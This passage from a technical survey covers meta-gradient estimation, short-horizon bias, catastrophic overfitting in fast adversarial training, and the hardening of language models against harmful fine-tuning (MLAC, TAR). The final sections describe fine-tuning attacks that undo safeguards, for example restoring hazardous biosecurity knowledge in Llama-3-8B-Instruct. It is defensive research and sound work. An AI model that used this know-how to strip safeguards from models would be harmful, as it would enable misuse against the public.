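which needs only products of Hessians and vectors, and which developers cut off after $m$ terms. Shaban and colleagues show that once the inner loop has converged, truncated differentiation through $m$ steps is the same calculation. In a direction of curvature $h$ the cut-off series recovers a fraction $1-(1-\alpha h)^m$ of the correct value, so the error falls mainly on slow directions.

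Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes a number of terms proportional to the condition number (the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest) times $\log(1/\epsilon)$, a standard result that Bohne, Kazantsev and colleagues (2026) state in *Your Hypergradient is Skewed*. For a condition number of 1,000 and an error of 1%, that is on the order of 4,600 terms. Conjugate gradients, a faster way to solve the same linear system, would need around 150 steps, because the number of steps grows with the square root of the condition number. Both methods assume strong convexity, which rules out the flat directions that a durable safeguard might rely on.

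In practice, each Hessian is estimated from a random batch, and the series multiplies these noisy estimates. Bohne and colleagues identify skewness as a source of error besides bias and variance. If the noise in individual Hessians is lopsided, as it can be with outliers or corrupted labels, multiplication can build up lopsided errors in the final gradient. They pair each noisy Hessian with its mirror image around a more accurate reference and average the two results. With reference $a$ and two factors $a+\delta_1$ and $a+\delta_2$, averaging their product with that of $a-\delta_1$ and $a-\delta_2$ gives $a^2+\delta_1\delta_2$, so the terms containing a single error cancel. Pairing does not reduce the error from cutting off the series. On four tasks, including data cleaning and imbalanced classification, their methods reduced the loss by 4% to 25% relative to the best competing method.

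### Randomized truncation

It is possible to remove the short-horizon bias on average without running every simulation to the end. Beatson and Adams (2019), in *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums*, build on a trick of John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Let $G_n$ be the gradient for an $n$-step inner loop, with $G_0=0$. The long-run gradient is a sum of differences,

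$$G_T=\sum_{n=1}^{T}(G_n-G_{n-1}).$$

The developer draws a random stopping point $N$ and gives extra weight to the differences that $N$ seldom reaches. The estimate is unbiased if, for each $n$, the weight on the $n$th difference averages to 1 over the random draws of $N$.

In a two-level version, the developer always computes the 64-step gradient. On a random 5% of updates, the developer also continues the simulation to step 1,000 and adds 20 times the difference between the 1,000-step gradient and the 64-step one. The estimate's average is exactly the 1,000-step gradient, and the average run is 111 steps long. But the estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation about 4.4 times the size of the difference between the two gradients.

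Beatson and Adams prove that with a convex outer objective, a randomized truncation can be relied on to minimize the outer loss, but no fixed truncation can. Computation and variance stay bounded even for an infinitely long inner loop, provided that the differences between successive truncations shrink geometrically or faster than $1/n^{3/2}$. A safeguard that holds for 800 steps and then collapses would not fit this pattern, because the differences would be small for most of the attack and large at the end. Nearly all the information would then come from the rare long runs, and the developer would see large swings between updates.

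Randomization lowers the average computing time but not the peak memory, since the hardware must still handle exact derivatives through the longest run. A developer could avoid this memory requirement by using first-order gradients at every length. This would give an unbiased estimate of the first-order gradient of the full attack, $s_T$, which removes the error from stopping early but keeps the error from dropping second derivatives.

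## Experiments on ordinary training: what a short horizon selects

The theory bounds the error from each shortcut, but not how often that error leads the outer loop to a bad choice. The best-controlled evidence comes from ordinary training, with no attacker involved. A researcher tuning the learning rate of a small network has enough compute to run the inner loop to its end, and can then compare the setting that a short horizon selects with the one that the full horizon selects.

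### The noisy quadratic model

Wu and colleagues, who named short-horizon bias, started from a model simple enough to solve exactly. The loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature $h_i$ in direction $i$. At each step, gradient descent receives the gradient of a shifted copy of the bowl, which has the correct curvature but a minimum displaced at random, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The displacement imitates the noise from training on small random batches. Write $A_i$ for the expected squared distance from the true minimum in direction $i$. The expected loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_iA_i$ plus a constant, and a step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes each $A_i$ to

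$$(1-\alpha h_i)^2A_i+\alpha^2h_i^2\sigma_i^2 .$$

The first term shrinks as the weights approach the minimum. The second is the noise the step adds. At every step, a greedy schedule picks the learning rate that gives the lowest expected loss one step later, so it optimizes over the shortest possible horizon.

With only one direction, the greedy learning rate and its effect are

$$\alpha=\frac{A}{h\,(A+\sigma^2)},\qquad \frac{1}{A_{\text{next}}}=\frac{1}{A}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

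A smaller $A$ now means a smaller $A$ at every later step, so the greedy schedule, which reduces the loss as fast as possible, is optimal at every horizon. The same is true in many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise.

The greedy schedule is also optimal without noise, however uneven the curvature, if it chooses both the learning rate and the momentum, which is the fraction of the previous step added to the current one. It then reproduces conjugate gradients, the linear solver mentioned earlier, which on a noise-free quadratic reaches the lowest loss that any gradient-based method can reach in a given number of steps.

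The trouble begins when a problem has both noise and uneven curvature, as most neural-network training does. Without momentum, the greedy learning rate becomes

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_i h_i^2A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)} .$$

Because of the powers of $h_i$, steep directions almost entirely determine the choice of learning rate. In those directions the weights soon get close to the minimum, and most of the remaining loss comes from noise. Lowering the learning rate removes that noise at once, so the greedy schedule lowers the rate. The weights then hardly move in the shallow directions, where progress takes many large steps.

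A small example shows how misleading the early loss can be. Suppose a steep direction has curvature 1 and noise variance 1, a shallow direction has curvature 0.01 and no noise, and each contributes 0.5 to the initial loss. The table compares the loss at two learning rates, leaving out the unavoidable constant. In the last column, both runs spend their final 50 steps lowering the learning rate on the schedule that is best for the steep direction.

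| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 500 steps | Loss after 450 steps and 50 steps of decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A developer who looked ahead 10 steps would choose the smaller learning rate, 0.1, and so would one who looked ahead 500 steps at a constant rate. But by step 500 the larger rate has removed nearly all the error in the shallow direction, and its remaining loss is noise, which a short decay eliminates. The smaller rate leaves about 40% of the shallow loss, which no quick decay can remove.

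Wu and colleagues simulated the same effect in 1,000 dimensions, with a spread of curvatures on which conjugate gradients converge as slowly as possible. Over 250 steps, they compared a greedy schedule, the best constant learning rate and momentum, and a schedule optimized as a whole for the final loss. The final losses were 63.86 for the greedy schedule, 42.19 for the constant one and 4.25 for the optimized one, so the greedy schedule did worse than making no adjustments. The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, while the loss in the 50 steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the learning rate. When they removed the noise and kept the curvatures, the greedy and optimized schedules coincided, as the theory predicts.

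### Learning rates for real networks

The neural-network experiments tested whether this happens outside the toy model. Wu and colleagues wanted any failure to come from the objective, not from poor optimization, so they tuned only a few numbers, computed exact meta-gradients, and gave the outer loop much more computation than anyone would use in practice.

In the offline version, they trained a small digit classifier repeatedly from the same point and fitted a schedule of the form

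$$\alpha_t=\frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/5000)^{\beta}},$$

where the outer loop chose the initial rate $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$. They tried horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The exponent selected at 100 steps was more than two orders of magnitude larger than the one selected at 20,000. When they ran each schedule for 20,000 steps, the 100-step schedule ended with a training loss over a thousand times higher than the 20,000-step schedule. Differences in classification error were less dramatic, but the 100-step network was still severely undertrained, and the 1,000-step one had a noticeably worse test error than those with longer horizons.

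The formula probably exaggerates the damage. Within 100 steps, even an exponent of 10 lowers the learning rate by only 18%, so the outer loop needs a very large exponent to produce some decay in that time. By step 20,000, an exponent of 10 has cut the learning rate by a factor of about ten million. Some of the failure therefore comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond the steps on which the outer loop fitted it. A developer who hardens a model against 64 attack steps and releases it to attackers who take thousands is also extrapolating, although no simple formula describes how the model behaves between those step counts.

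The online experiments avoid this extrapolation because the outer loop keeps adjusting the settings while the network trains. Wu and colleagues used a horizon of only five steps to tune the learning rate and momentum of the digit classifier and of a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After every 10 ordinary training steps, the outer loop made 100 updates to the settings. Adjustment stopped after 25,000 training steps, and the network then trained for another 25,000 with a steadily falling learning rate. The outer loop quickly reduced the learning rate to a very small value, regardless of where it started, and training became very slow. A hand-tuned constant rate did much better. Across the experiments, they report that the selected learning rates were too small by several orders of magnitude, even at a horizon of 100 steps.

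A further experiment removed the noise from the simulation by using a single batch for all five steps. The outer loop then made the opposite error, choosing very large learning rates, and training became unstable. With the same short horizon, the direction of the error depended on how realistic the simulated steps were.

Better outer optimization does not fix the bias caused by a short horizon. In some early trials, Wu and colleagues saw poorly optimized settings get stuck at values that happened to work well. They warn against relying on this, because a better outer optimizer would then make the final network worse.

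### Truncated windows in reinforcement learning

Exact derivatives with respect to a learning rate take little compute because the learning rate is a single number. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of truncating the derivatives themselves. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The agent learns in the inner loop, and the outer loop tunes settings of the learning process.

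Their main test used a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of 30 options with different average payoffs. The outer loop tuned two learning rates, one for early updates and one for late ones. The researchers picked a random window of consecutive updates from the agent's lifetime and counted rewards and derivatives only inside it. The window therefore combines a short-horizon objective with truncated differentiation, so their effects can't be separated in the results. To find the true meta-gradient, the researchers reran the learning process with slightly different settings and measured the change in reward.

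The bias generally fell as the window grew from 1 update towards the full 79, but the uncertainty ranges for several window lengths overlapped, and Vuorio and colleagues suggest that a longer window may sometimes increase the bias. The variance rose much more clearly. The only unbiased derivative-based estimate used the full window and a sampling correction, which accounts for how changing the settings changes the agent's actions and hence the data it learns from. Its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the simplest estimate, which used a one-update window. The simplest estimate was also about ten times smaller than the true gradient, which alone would lower its variance by a factor of about 100.

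Evolution strategies, the derivative-free approach, need no sampling correction. In the bandit problem, their variance was high, but lower than that of the unbiased derivative-based estimate. Vuorio and colleagues expect this advantage to increase as the inner loop gets longer, because the variance of evolution strategies grows more slowly.

Results were less favourable on a harder test, in which an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two objects. One object was rewarded and the other penalized, and they swapped roles every 6,400 time steps. The outer loop trained a small network to decide how strongly to encourage random exploration. Across windows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates, window length largely determined which solution the outer loop reached. The sampling correction seemed to help with the shorter windows but made learning very slow with the longer ones. Evolution strategies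 learned quickly at first, then drifted away from the solution they had found. Each configuration had only three random seeds, and the researchers concluded that none of the methods was good enough to train complex outer-loop networks.

Some of this noise should be absent when a developer hardens a model against fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. The data in such an attack doesn't depend on the model, so simulating it requires no sampling correction. If the attacker used reinforcement learning, the data would depend on the model, and the correction and its noise would return.

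### Estimated and true meta-gradients compared

In *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)*, Sanu, Aragón and Bessa (2026) checked their estimated meta-gradient directly on a problem with a known solution. They did this before applying their method to topology optimization, in which software decides where to place material in a mechanical part. The test problem has two outer and two inner variables, and the inner problem has an exact solution for every setting of the outer variables.

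They first located the apparent optimum of the outer objective after different numbers of inner steps, from 50 random starting points. With few steps, the apparent optimum differed from the true one. As the number of steps increased, the gap narrowed and eventually closed. This is short-horizon bias again, this time without gradient noise.

They then compared two estimates of the meta-gradient with the true one, at 225 outer points and from 100 inner starting points each. One estimate differentiated through every inner step. The other, which they call pseudo first-order, set the inner Hessian to zero but kept the direct effect of the outer variables on each step. In the notation used earlier for settings, it replaces the sum of products by

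$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}B_t\,s_T .$$

Keeping $B_t$ is essential for a setting, because treating the whole inner loop as a constant would give no gradient. Starting weights have no direct effect on updates after the beginning, so for them the pseudo first-order method reduces to the ordinary first-order approximation.

Both estimates pointed in nearly the same direction as the true gradient when the inner loop was short, but became less accurate as it grew longer. Their size relative to the true gradient also increased, eventually by several orders of magnitude. The pseudo first-order estimate was more stable, which Sanu and colleagues attribute to its omission of the Hessians, whose repeated multiplication causes part of the growth. A longer inner loop moved the apparent optimum closer to the true one but made the gradient towards it less reliable, especially when the second derivatives were kept.

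The result is evidence against always ranking exact methods above approximate ones, but several features of the test limit how far it generalizes. The inner loop used Adam, whose rescaling can make derivatives very large near a solution, where gradients are small. The inner problem also has negative curvature in places, which can make the derivatives grow further. And, as with the curse of unrolling, the true gradient in this comparison is that of the fully converged inner problem, not that of an attack that stops after $T$ steps.

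Their complete method works well with very few inner steps. In 72 runs on the test problem, it simulated a single step for most outer updates. Warm-starting made this possible by letting many short runs add up to a long one. When every simulation restarted from the same point, as a simulated attack must, the outer loop often got stuck far from the optimum.

### Exact meta-gradients over whole runs

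The experiments of 2018 and 2022 used small networks because larger ones required too much compute. By 2025, larger networks had become feasible for some kinds of outer variable. Engstrom and colleagues used the snapshot method described earlier to compute exact meta-gradients for models of up to 2 billion weights and for runs of thousands of steps.

One of their experiments is close to a full-horizon version of the one by Wu and colleagues. They tuned the entire learning-rate schedule of a CIFAR-10 classifier, starting from a deliberately poor constant rate. After 50 outer updates, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules tried in a grid search. This shows that gradient-based tuning can find a good schedule when the objective covers the whole run, but it is not a controlled comparison with the 2018 experiment, because the network and the form of the schedule differ.

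An experiment by Engstrom and colleagues also bears on the problem of redesigned training. They used a smoother version of the classifier, with a different type of pooling among other changes, and optimized the pixels of 1,000 of the 40,000 training images to do as much damage as possible. This reduced the trained classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. In a standard training routine, the same images reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the effect remained after the inner loop changed. This gives some reason to hope that a safeguard optimized against a smoothed attack would also work against an ordinary one. In this experiment, however, the adversary computed the meta-gradients and the victim did not try to adapt.

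Engstrom and colleagues did not differentiate through the whole training run for their largest models. When selecting data for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they introduced the data weights at step 2,800 of 3,125. For the language model Gemma-2B, they introduced them 150 steps before the end. These gradients are exact for a change made at that step, but the method uses them to estimate a training example's value throughout the run, so it is a form of truncated differentiation. The selected data still worked well. On CLIP, it improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on no filtering. Gemma-2B's accuracy on BBH, a reasoning test, rose from 35.2% to 36.7%.

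Kemaev and colleagues reduced the memory and computing time needed for each differentiated step. Standard software multiplies by a Hessian with two backward passes and stores the intermediate results of the inner one. Because the Hessian is symmetric, a forward pass over the gradient calculation gives the same product without that storage. On language models of up to 16 billion weights, this reduced the memory for activations by about 90% on GPUs and 96% on Google's TPUs, and shortened computing time by up to 25% in their comparison of tasks. But the snapshots of the weights still take up as much memory as before.

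By 2026 researchers were using exact meta-gradients for practical work. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) estimate in *MAGIC* that tracing one CIFAR-10 prediction back to its training data takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *GUILD* (2026) uses the same technique to choose demonstrations for training robots.

At larger scale, whole runs still take too much compute to differentiate repeatedly. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a rule for weighting the data used to train reward models, which score the answers of language models. They divided each run into segments and updated the rule after each one, starting the next segment where the last had ended. Depending on the experiment, a segment was the whole run, a tenth of it or a twentieth. On one test of science, mathematics and coding questions, the learned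 weights reduced the loss by 15% compared with unweighted training. Performance was significantly worse with segments of around one step, which Driss and colleagues suggest may explain some earlier failures of the approach. Short-horizon bias therefore affects data weighting as well as learning rates. The results also suggest that a moderately shortened horizon can be good enough, at least when successive segments continue the same run.

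| Study | Outer variable | Model | Inner steps differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | Learning-rate schedule; pixels of training images | Small image classifiers | The whole run |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Choice of image–text data | CLIP | Last 325 of 3,125 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Choice of instruction data | Gemma-2B, training a small set of added weights | Last 150 |
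| Kemaev and colleagues | Learning rates, starting weights or data weights | Language models of 57 to 306 million weights | 2, 4 or 8 |
| Driss and colleagues | Rule for weighting data | Mostly a language model of 500 million weights | The whole run, or a tenth or twentieth at a time |

None of these studies differentiates through a 1,000-step training run with respect to the starting weights of a model with billions of parameters. A developer would need to do this to harden such a model against a 1,000-step attack without truncation or a first-order approximation.

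### From learning rates to safeguards

The experiments tune settings such as learning rates and data weights, so they show that a short horizon can select the wrong values, but not that it selects weak safeguards. How far the results apply to safeguards depends on why the short horizon failed.

It failed in the noisy quadratic model because the early loss contains almost no information about shallow directions. That part of the explanation also applies to hardening, where the band of curvatures described earlier corresponds to the shallow directions.

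Greedy schedules are optimal without noise because the outer loop chooses again at every step and can respond to the outcome of the last one. A developer chooses the released weights only once, so this optimality does not carry over. The two-step attack described at the start had only one direction and no noise, yet the one-step objective still stopped at the wrong weight. Removing the noise from a simulated attack, or evening out its curvature, would therefore not make a short horizon safe.

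The size and direction of the error are harder to generalize to hardened models. Wu and colleagues used the same five-step horizon and got learning rates that were far too small or far too large, depending on whether the simulated batches varied. A hardened model's protection might likewise fail soon after the simulated attack ends, or it might happen to last much longer. Experiments on hardened models are needed to show which is more common.

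Their warning about better optimization suggests a test. If a safeguard's main weakness is its short horizon, more outer updates or more accurate derivatives at the same $K$ should improve resistance to $K$-step attacks but do little for longer ones, or even make the model more vulnerable to them. If resistance to longer attacks also improves, the earlier weakness probably came from inadequate training or inaccurate gradients.

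## Experiments on image classifiers: training against one-step attacks

Researchers were training image classifiers against simulated attackers years before anyone hardened language models against fine-tuning. The attacker changes a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the classifier mislabels it. In adversarial training, the developer runs such an attack on each training image and trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly. The inner loop changes the image rather than the weights, so a thorough attack takes tens of steps instead of thousands. Researchers can therefore train one classifier with a crude inner loop and another with a thorough one, and compare them.

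### One-step and many-step attacks

Write $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the attacker's change and $\ell$ for the classifier's loss. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, state the problem as

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\;\ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the change to every pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a common limit is 8/255, or 8 levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

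The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the inner search with a single step,

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell\big),$$

which moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss is linear within the allowed range, this is the worst possible change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips any pixel that leaves the range. Training against an $N$-step PGD attack is typically $N$ times slower than ordinary training.

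With either attack, the developer normally treats the resulting $\delta$ as a constant when updating the weights, much like the first-order approximation in hardening. One-step training therefore uses a crude search to find $\delta$ and also ignores the derivatives of $\delta$ with respect to the weights.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against several one-step attacks, then tested each classifier with a 50-step PGD attack restarted from 10 random points.

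| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
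| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

"Fast Is Better Than Free" calls a sudden failure of one-step training catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD, a many-step attack, drops to zero even on the training images, so the problem is not a failure to generalize to new images. Stopping the run without a random start before it collapsed preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but accuracy on clean images was only 71.14%. Adding a random start worked so well that the paper concludes defenders don't need strong attacks during training. One-step training also did as well as many-step training on small networks that read handwritten digits, where robustness could be calculated exactly, so a crude inner loop can produce real protection.

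Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one collapse during training. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. The one-step attack was a good approximation for most of the run, until training changed the model and made it a poor one.

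### How training defeats the one-step attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the change with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed range. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that range and near 0 if the two gradients point in almost unrelated directions. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

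A one-dimensional example shows why this makes the one-step attack fail. Let $s$ be the distance moved from the original image, in brightness levels, with a limit of 8. Suppose the loss is initially $0.1s$, so FGSM jumps to $s=8$ and finds the worst loss, 0.8. Training then changes the loss to $0.8s-0.1s^2$. The gradient at the original image still points outwards, so FGSM still jumps to $s=8$, where the loss is now zero. An attack with steps of 2 reaches a loss of 1.2 and then 1.6 at $s=4$, where it stops because the gradient is zero. The training loss that the developer sees has fallen from 0.8 to zero, but the worst loss has doubled to 1.6.

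Real classifiers show this pattern. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed classifier, trained with steps of 8/255, against one-step attacks of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with only one layer of four filters, where one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero made gradient alignment recover from 0.08 to 0.71.

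It is less clear that the outer loop is rewarded for bending the loss surface. The jump in FGSM accuracy suggests that it is, but Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches and found that the training loss hardly changed. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A developer who watched only the training loss would get no warning of this. Along a straight line from a running average of recent weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Pan interprets this as drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss. In plain FGSM training, however, the running average drifts too, which Pan attributes to a persistent bias, so random noise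 does not fully explain the drift.

A slightly stronger test may not reveal the failure. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack with small steps rose to 86% while the model was failing under the ten-step attack.

Researchers also disagree about what changes inside the network. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the model almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the training attack as the trigger. Both accounts are compatible with a strongly curved loss surface.

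### Random starts and gradient alignment

The random start postpones the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable $\epsilon$ from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it also delayed the collapse during training, from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that random starts simply make the average change smaller, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. To test this, they removed the randomness and shortened the step from 8/255 to 7/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

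Their own remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at $\epsilon = 32/255$, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient. Training against two-step PGD also collapsed at larger values of $\epsilon$.

Using a stronger attack occasionally can be enough to prevent a lasting collapse in robustness. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training with a random start collapsed after around 15,000 batches. FGSM training without a random start stayed robust if it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began, though the model overfitted and recovered several times. This remedy requires a test that detects the collapse and enough compute to run a many-step attack at least occasionally.

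### Restoring the missing derivative

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, treated the attack explicitly as an inner problem. If $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the attack's result, the meta-gradient is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,\delta^*)+\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta\ell(\theta,\delta^*).$$

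The second term describes how changing the weights would alter the attack. This term vanishes in FGSM because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Their method, Fast-BAT, uses the gradient itself instead of its sign and adds the second term to each update. They tested it against 50-step PGD, keeping the best checkpoint from each run.

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 16/255 | Training time (minutes) |
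|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 45.49% | 21.83% | 7.7 |
| One step with GradAlign | 47.27% | 26.01% | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 48.83% | 27.69% | 20.5 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 50.63% | 31.11% | 121.5 |

Fast-BAT was more robust than the other fast methods, but only partly because of the restored term. By default, it also takes a gradient step to choose the point from which it computes the attack. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that point with uniform random noise, the classifier suffered catastrophic overfitting again, even with the restored term. Because of this extra step, two-step PGD is a fairer comparison, and Fast-BAT was still more robust by 4.2 percentage points at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255.

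Fast-BAT is also a rough approximation. The chain rule weights both terms of the gradient equally, but at a perturbation size of 16/255, the best setting gave the second term a learning rate 1/80 of the first term's. Doubling that rate lowered accuracy under PGD from 27.69% to 21.42%, and cutting it by about a third lowered accuracy to 20.53%. The method also assumes that the loss has no curvature with respect to the input, an assumption that fails when a model collapses. Including the curvature raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but this was measured in models that had not collapsed.

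When the attacker simply maximizes the developer's loss, the second term vanishes if the search reaches an exact maximum. This follows from Zhang and colleagues' own optimality conditions, although they argue that the limits on $\delta$ prevent it. A pixel held at its limit stays there when the weights change slightly, so $d\delta^*/d\theta$ is zero for that pixel. For any other pixel the loss is flat, so $\nabla_\delta\ell$ is zero. Dropping the term therefore causes an error only because the search stops before the maximum. This helps explain why seven-step training did best even though it also drops the term. For image classifiers, the crude search seems to matter more than the missing derivatives.

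### Results in 2026

By 2026, one-step training had nearly caught up with many-step training on standard tests. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained classifiers with more than twenty methods under the same conditions and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, many-step training with weight averaging reached 50.5% accuracy under attack in 117 minutes of training. The best one-step method, NuAT, reached 50.1% in 49 minutes by penalizing differences between the classifier's outputs on clean and attacked images. GradAlign reached 48.0%, and a later bilevel method, FGSM-PCO, reached 48.5%. Plain FGSM scored 37.3% instead of zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD.

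NuAT's success on one dataset did not extend to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It scored only 14.4% there, compared with 26.9% for many-step training.

Newer remedies detect signs of the collapse or adapt the attack in response. Teymourian and colleagues compare two gradients that one-step training already computes, one at the start of the attack and one at its end. In one run, agreement between the gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Their method uses similar information to shorten the attack's steps when the loss surface curves, and they report that it consistently prevented the collapse.

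Pan instead resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. The underlying method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% with resets, but four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The ten-step check can also miss a collapse, as it did with one model that kept its high score on the check while its robustness on the test set disappeared.

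Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, restore the second term without access to the attacker's objective. Their method, LeGo-BiO, changes one weight at a time and measures how the attack's output changes. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 39.08%, compared with 39.84% for Fast-BAT, 36.44% for GradAlign and 32.56% for random-start one-step training. It had the highest accuracy on clean images, 77.18%. LeGo-BiO trained against PGD, so its advantage over one-step training may come partly from the stronger attack.

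Qiu and colleagues also prove that if the attack's output stays a distance $d$ from the true worst case, the squared meta-gradient is guaranteed only to fall to a level proportional to $d^2$ times the number of weights. More outer training does not lower that level. A full pass over the weights requires running the attack once per weight, plus one more time, which would be impractical for a language model with billions of weights.

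### Differences from fine-tuning attacks

The limit on each pixel makes the attacker's search much easier to approximate, because an image attack achieves most of its possible effect within a few steps. In the benchmark of Pan and Yao, random-start one-step classifiers scored 49.2% under ten-step PGD and 48.3% under 50-step PGD. A fine-tuning attack can move the weights any distance, so 1,000 steps may reach weights that 64 steps cannot. The success of seven-step training on images is therefore weak evidence that a short simulation is enough to harden a model against fine-tuning.

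Catastrophic overfitting does not directly demonstrate short-horizon bias, because FGSM fails differently from a short simulation of fine-tuning. FGSM covers the whole permitted distance in one inaccurate step, whereas the simulation may take realistic steps but stop too early. The outer variable also plays a different role, since a classifier's weights affect every step of the image attack, as a setting would, while a hardened model's weights are only the starting point of the fine-tuning attack.

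Hardening methods can likewise train a model to defeat the simulated attacker without stopping a real one. If a method always simulates the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps, the outer loop optimizes against a single fixed attack. Some hardened language models show an early spike in the attacker's loss, which could be a sign of this. The result at 2/255 suggests testing such models with gentler attacks as well as stronger ones, because a lower learning rate might avoid an obstacle that stops the simulated attack.

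## Experiments on hardening language models against harmful fine-tuning

By 2022, researchers were simulating fine-tuning attacks on small language models. Later methods apply the same idea to models with billions of weights, and differ mainly in how much of the attack they simulate and what they measure at the end.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make a released model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do better to train a new model from scratch. A defender can make adaptation harder by increasing the number of examples or training steps the model needs to learn the task. The paper's method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the attacker's training in an inner loop and looks for starting weights from which the model learns the harmful task poorly.

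In tests on a small model from the early BERT family of language models, MLAC largely prevented the model from learning to identify people's gender, while still letting it learn to classify their professions. Simpler adversarial losses, without the inner loop, did little to make the attacker's task harder. Tamirisa and colleagues add that, in the MLAC experiments, longer inner loops gave protection that generalized better to real attacks.

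MLAC's outer loss is the negative of the attacker's loss. Under the small-step expansion given earlier, this is the most favourable case for a first-order approximation, because the term the approximation drops points in the same direction as the term it keeps. Experiments with TAR nevertheless gave reasons to choose a different loss.

### How TAR works

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) first installs an ordinary safeguard, then makes it durable. To remove hazardous knowledge from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Tamirisa and colleagues first scramble its internal activations on hazardous text. They assign each token (a word or piece of a word) a fixed random vector, and training turns the activations towards it. An ordinary language-modelling loss on harmless text protects the model's other abilities.

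Fine-tuning attacks largely undo the first-stage safeguard. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, the safeguard lowered the model's accuracy from 70.5% to 27.3%, but the attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average. When the researchers ran only the second stage, accuracy was 47.3% before the attacks and 35.5% after them. The first stage therefore lowers accuracy more initially, but the second makes the model more resistant to the attacks.

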